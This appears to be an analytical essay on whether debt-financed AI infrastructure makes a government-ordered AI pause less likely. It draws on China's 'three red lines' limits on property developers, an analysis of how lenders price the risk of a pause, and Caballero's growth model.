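Bessent's actions in the summer are more revealing. Yields on long-term Treasury bonds had risen to their highest since 2007, and AI companies were competing with the government for the same investors. He suggested that the companies sell medium-term bonds instead of long-term ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* He also announced that the Treasury would buy back more of its long-term bonds. Rebecca Patterson, one of the podcast's hosts, said he wanted lower interest rates but also needed AI companies to keep spending.

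This is good evidence that the government depends on AI spending for growth, but weaker evidence for the debt argument, because a construction moratorium would relieve part of Bessent's problem. AI companies would sell fewer bonds, so the Treasury would have less competition for investors' money.

Some legislators have proposed halts despite the debt. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The AI Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties. But sponsoring a bill that may never pass is much easier than signing an order that could hurt millions of people's pensions. A better test of whether the debt deters officials would be a decision by one who had the power to order a long halt and good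 reason to use it, but no such case has arisen yet.

### How officials would weigh the danger

Debt changes the decision on whether to pause AI only when the danger from AI is neither very small nor very large. Suppose a pause would cost the economy $600 billion if AI companies had no debt. Suppose also that, because of their debt, a pause would raise the chance of a $3.2 trillion credit crisis by 10 percentage points. This adds $320 billion to the pause's expected cost, for a total of $920 billion. The debt then changes the decision only if the expected harm that a pause would prevent is between $600 billion and $920 billion.

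| Expected harm that the pause would prevent | Without the debt | With the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $600 billion | Do not pause | Do not pause |
| $600 billion to $920 billion | Pause | Do not pause |
| More than $920 billion | Pause | Pause |

These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to other numbers. If officials believed that a model could kill millions of people, the financial cost of a pause would be small in comparison. AI could therefore be too big to pause over a moderate or doubtful danger but not over an obvious one.

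Officials who want to keep their jobs may give too much weight to the financial damage from a pause. If a pension fund loses money, voters can see the loss and know whom to blame. They can't see a disaster that the pause prevented, and critics can say it would never have happened. This bias is the best reason to take seriously the argument that AI is too big to pause, even though a credit crisis is unlikely.

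Governments are more willing to accept economic damage once harm is visible. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press. In March 2020, US governors closed businesses in the middle of a financial panic, accepting severe economic damage because people were already dying. Many states began to reopen within about two months, partly because of that damage. A preventive AI pause would begin without such visible harm, so debt is more likely to deter it than to deter a response to a disaster.

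### China's limits on property developers

China shows what can happen when a government restricts a heavily indebted industry. In August 2020 its central bank and housing ministry gave a group of large developers three borrowing limits, which became known as the "three red lines":

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Liabilities as a share of assets, leaving out buyers' advance payments | At most 70% |
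| Debt minus cash, as a share of the owners' equity | At most 100% |
| Cash as a share of short-term debt | At least 100% |

A developer that met all three limits could increase its debt by up to 15% a year. Each breach lowered that ceiling by 5 percentage points, so a developer that broke all three could not add any debt. The developers had until mid-2023 to comply.

The Chinese authorities had good reason to expect trouble. Property and related industries made up about a quarter of China's economy, a far larger share than AI investment is of the US economy. Evergrande, one of the largest developers, broke all three limits and owed more than $300 billion, including what it owed suppliers and home buyers. That is more than half of the $545 billion of AI debt in Hepp's inventory that the hyperscalers do not owe directly.

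Evergrande began missing bond payments in September 2021, and the rating agency Fitch declared it in default that December. China's official statistics show that the floor area of new building projects fell by 39% in 2022, and sales of new buildings, mostly homes, fell by 24%. By 2024, new projects were about two-thirds below their 2020 level. Covid-19 lockdowns and weaker demand for housing contributed to the decline, along with the borrowing limits.

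In the summer of 2022, buyers in many cities refused to pay mortgages on homes that developers had not finished. The authorities began to ease their policy, and in November they issued 16 support measures, which let banks extend developers' loans and encouraged lending to finish homes. They also gave banks more time to meet separate limits on property lending and made it easier for developers to sell bonds and shares. In 2024 the central bank offered 300 billion yuan (about $42 billion) to help finance purchases of unsold homes.

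China's property collapse has not caused a general banking crisis. Chinese banks classed only about 1.5% of their loans as bad at the end of 2024, a lower share than before the developer Evergrande defaulted. That figure understates their bad loans, because regulators had encouraged them to extend loans to struggling developers. In 2025 the government put 500 billion yuan of new capital into four large state-owned banks.

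China's regulators imposed the limits even though developers owed so much, so a large debt does not always stop a government from acting. They kept the limits in force for about a year after Evergrande first missed payments. When they eased, they mainly protected home buyers, banks and the surviving developers. Evergrande got no rescue, and a Hong Kong court ordered its liquidation in January 2024.

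But Chinese regulators had an easier task than US regulators would have in an AI pause, for two reasons. They restricted property developers because they thought the debt itself was dangerous, so they did not have to weigh financial stability against a different goal such as safety. The Chinese state also controls the largest banks and can tell them to keep lending, whereas the US government would have to persuade or pay private funds and insurers to do so.

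China's retreat from its limits is the more worrying part for supporters of an AI pause. China's later support did not undo the limits' main effect, because buyers stayed away and construction kept falling. But an AI lab that still had its chips and staff could resume training within days of a pause ending. If the danger remained, ending the pause early would lose most of what it had gained. China's experience and the quick reopening of US states in 2020 suggest that financial damage is more likely to shorten a pause than to prevent one.

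### Whether waiting makes a pause costlier

Suppose a pause today would cost lenders $100 billion, and the debt at risk grows by 30% a year. If lenders would lose the same share of that debt whenever the pause came, a pause in three years would cost them about $220 billion. If there were a 50% chance that a government would need a pause then, waiting would cost lenders an expected $110 billion, slightly more than pausing now. If the chance were only 20%, the expected cost would be $44 billion.

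Growing debt is therefore a reason to pause early if a pause will probably be needed anyway, and a reason to restrain borrowing if not. This reasoning leaves out the benefits of waiting. Officials may learn more about the danger, and the economy keeps the output that a pause would have stopped.

Delaying a pause can also give more people a reason to oppose it. West told senators that New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans had invested in a Blue Owl fund that helped finance Meta's Hyperion campus. Officials in both states now have some interest in seeing the campus's debts repaid. Unlike those who say AI is too big to pause, West argues that Congress should step in before a crisis occurs. She wants closer oversight and no bailout rather than a pause, but her argument for acting early also applies to a pause.

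Limits on new borrowing, like China's but set a few years before any halt, could reduce the damage without stopping any AI work. If companies borrowed less, short-term debt such as five-year chip loans would shrink quickly, but long-term debt such as Hyperion's would shrink much more slowly.

### Lenders who expect no pause

If lenders believe that debt will deter regulators from ordering a pause, they will charge less for the risk of one. Companies can then borrow more, and the added debt gives regulators more reason to hold back.

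The SPV in the earlier example can pay lenders $250 million a year for 15 years if they require a coverage ratio of 1.2. Suppose lenders would charge 6% interest if a pause were impossible, and that they expect to lose 30% of the loan if a pause happens.

| Lenders' estimate of the chance of a pause each year | Interest rate | Most the SPV can borrow | Owners' share of the $2.6 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
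| 1% | 6.3% | $2.38 billion | $0.22 billion |
| 10% | 9% | $2.02 billion | $0.58 billion |

Lenders who think a pause is very unlikely lend about $370 million more, so the owners have much less of their own money invested to absorb losses. Expecting a bailout would have the same effect.

There is little direct evidence that lenders reason this way. Dow Jones quotes James Pruskowski of the investment firm Hennion & Walsh, who compared the AI revolution to building the US highway system and called it "too big to fail". He was talking about government support if funding dried up, not about a pause. Yglesias writes that even people who worry about AI catastrophe have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares. They think rapid progress matters more for share prices than the chance of disaster. That belief would keep prices high even if nobody had thought about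 regulators' incentives.

Fund managers also have personal reasons to keep lending. Patterson says on the CFR podcast that a manager who sells too early may lose clients or be fired if the boom continues for another year or two. Many investors evidently hold the debt even though they see the danger. In a Bank of America survey she cites, almost 40% of fund managers named hyperscalers' capital spending as the most likely source of a panic in debt markets.

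On September 14, 2026, AFP's *Slow the AI race?* described investors weighing the potential cost of an AI slowdown and called AI optimism the main driver of the past year's stock-market gains.

If regulators stated in advance what would lead to a pause and how long it would last, they could weaken the belief that they will never act. Lenders could then price the risk while companies were still deciding what to build. A vague threat would work badly, because lenders might ignore it for years and then panic. China's debt limits were at least precise enough for a property developer to calculate how much it could borrow.

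### Why a late correction can be better for growth

Considering only debt, an early pause looks better than a late one. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) gives a reason to think a late pause would be better for growth. In its model, an economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital, and data centers and other AI equipment are widely used only at the high level. More AI capital shifts income toward its owners, who save more as they grow richer. Their savings push down interest rates, which makes it easier to sustain a large stock of capital.

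An economy that starts at the low level does not reach the high one if investors judge returns correctly. It needs a period in which they expect too much. Their optimism raises share prices and investment, then fades as actual returns disappoint them:

x<sub>t</sub> = x<sub>0</sub> / (1 + h<sub>0</sub>t)

Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the extra annual return that investors expect at first, *h*<sub>0</sub> is how quickly they learn, and *t* is the number of years. If investors expect an extra 4 percentage points at first and *h*<sub>0</sub> is 0.5, the expectation falls to 2 points after two years and 1 point after six.

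The result depends on how much capital companies have built by the time optimism falls too low. If capital has passed a threshold by then, share prices fall but the economy keeps growing toward the high level, where wages are higher. If it hasn't, investment collapses and the economy gradually returns to where it began. Shareholders lose in both cases because prices fall, but wages never drop below their starting level.

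A pause that ended the optimism early could therefore prevent a lasting economic gain, while the same pause a few years later might only lower share prices. This is an argument against pausing early, but the model does not include debt, a legal halt or any danger from AI. Caballero also describes his figures as illustrative, so they cannot show whether the US economy has passed the threshold.

A pause also differs from the correction he describes. A short halt might leave investors' long-term expectations intact, and building would then resume. A long construction moratorium could push the economy back below the threshold even after it had crossed it, because equipment wears out. If capital were 40% above the threshold and a fifth of it wore out each year, it would fall below the threshold during the second year without any new investment.

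### If a credit bust comes first

Lenders may slow AI before any government does. Companies expect to spend another $1 trillion on AI in 2027 and similar amounts each year into 2030, according to Dow Jones. Peter Berezin, chief economist at BCA Research, estimates that the five hyperscalers would need annual revenue of about $4.3 trillion to $7.2 trillion to justify that spending. West cites Financial Times reporting that 40% of the data centers planned for 2026 were behind schedule, so some of the buildout is already slowing without a government order.

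A bust could make a later pause cheaper. Suppose a pause during the boom would cost lenders $140 billion. After a bust that had already cost them $100 billion, a pause might add only $60 billion, because many of the weakest borrowers would already have defaulted. Companies would also have canceled some of the projects that a moratorium would have blocked.

Officials might still find the decision harder. Insurers and funds would have less money to absorb another loss, so a smaller shock could do more damage. A government dealing with unemployment and falling share prices would also want AI investment to recover. China's regulators eased their limits under this kind of pressure.

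A bust is also a poor substitute for a pause because it stops the companies with the weakest finances, which may not be the ones doing the most dangerous work. In the autumn 2026 sell-off, hyperscalers could still borrow far more easily than CoreWeave. In a bust, Google and Meta could keep training frontier models from their own income long after neoclouds ran out of money. They could also buy or rent the failed companies' chips at low prices, which would make large training runs cheaper.
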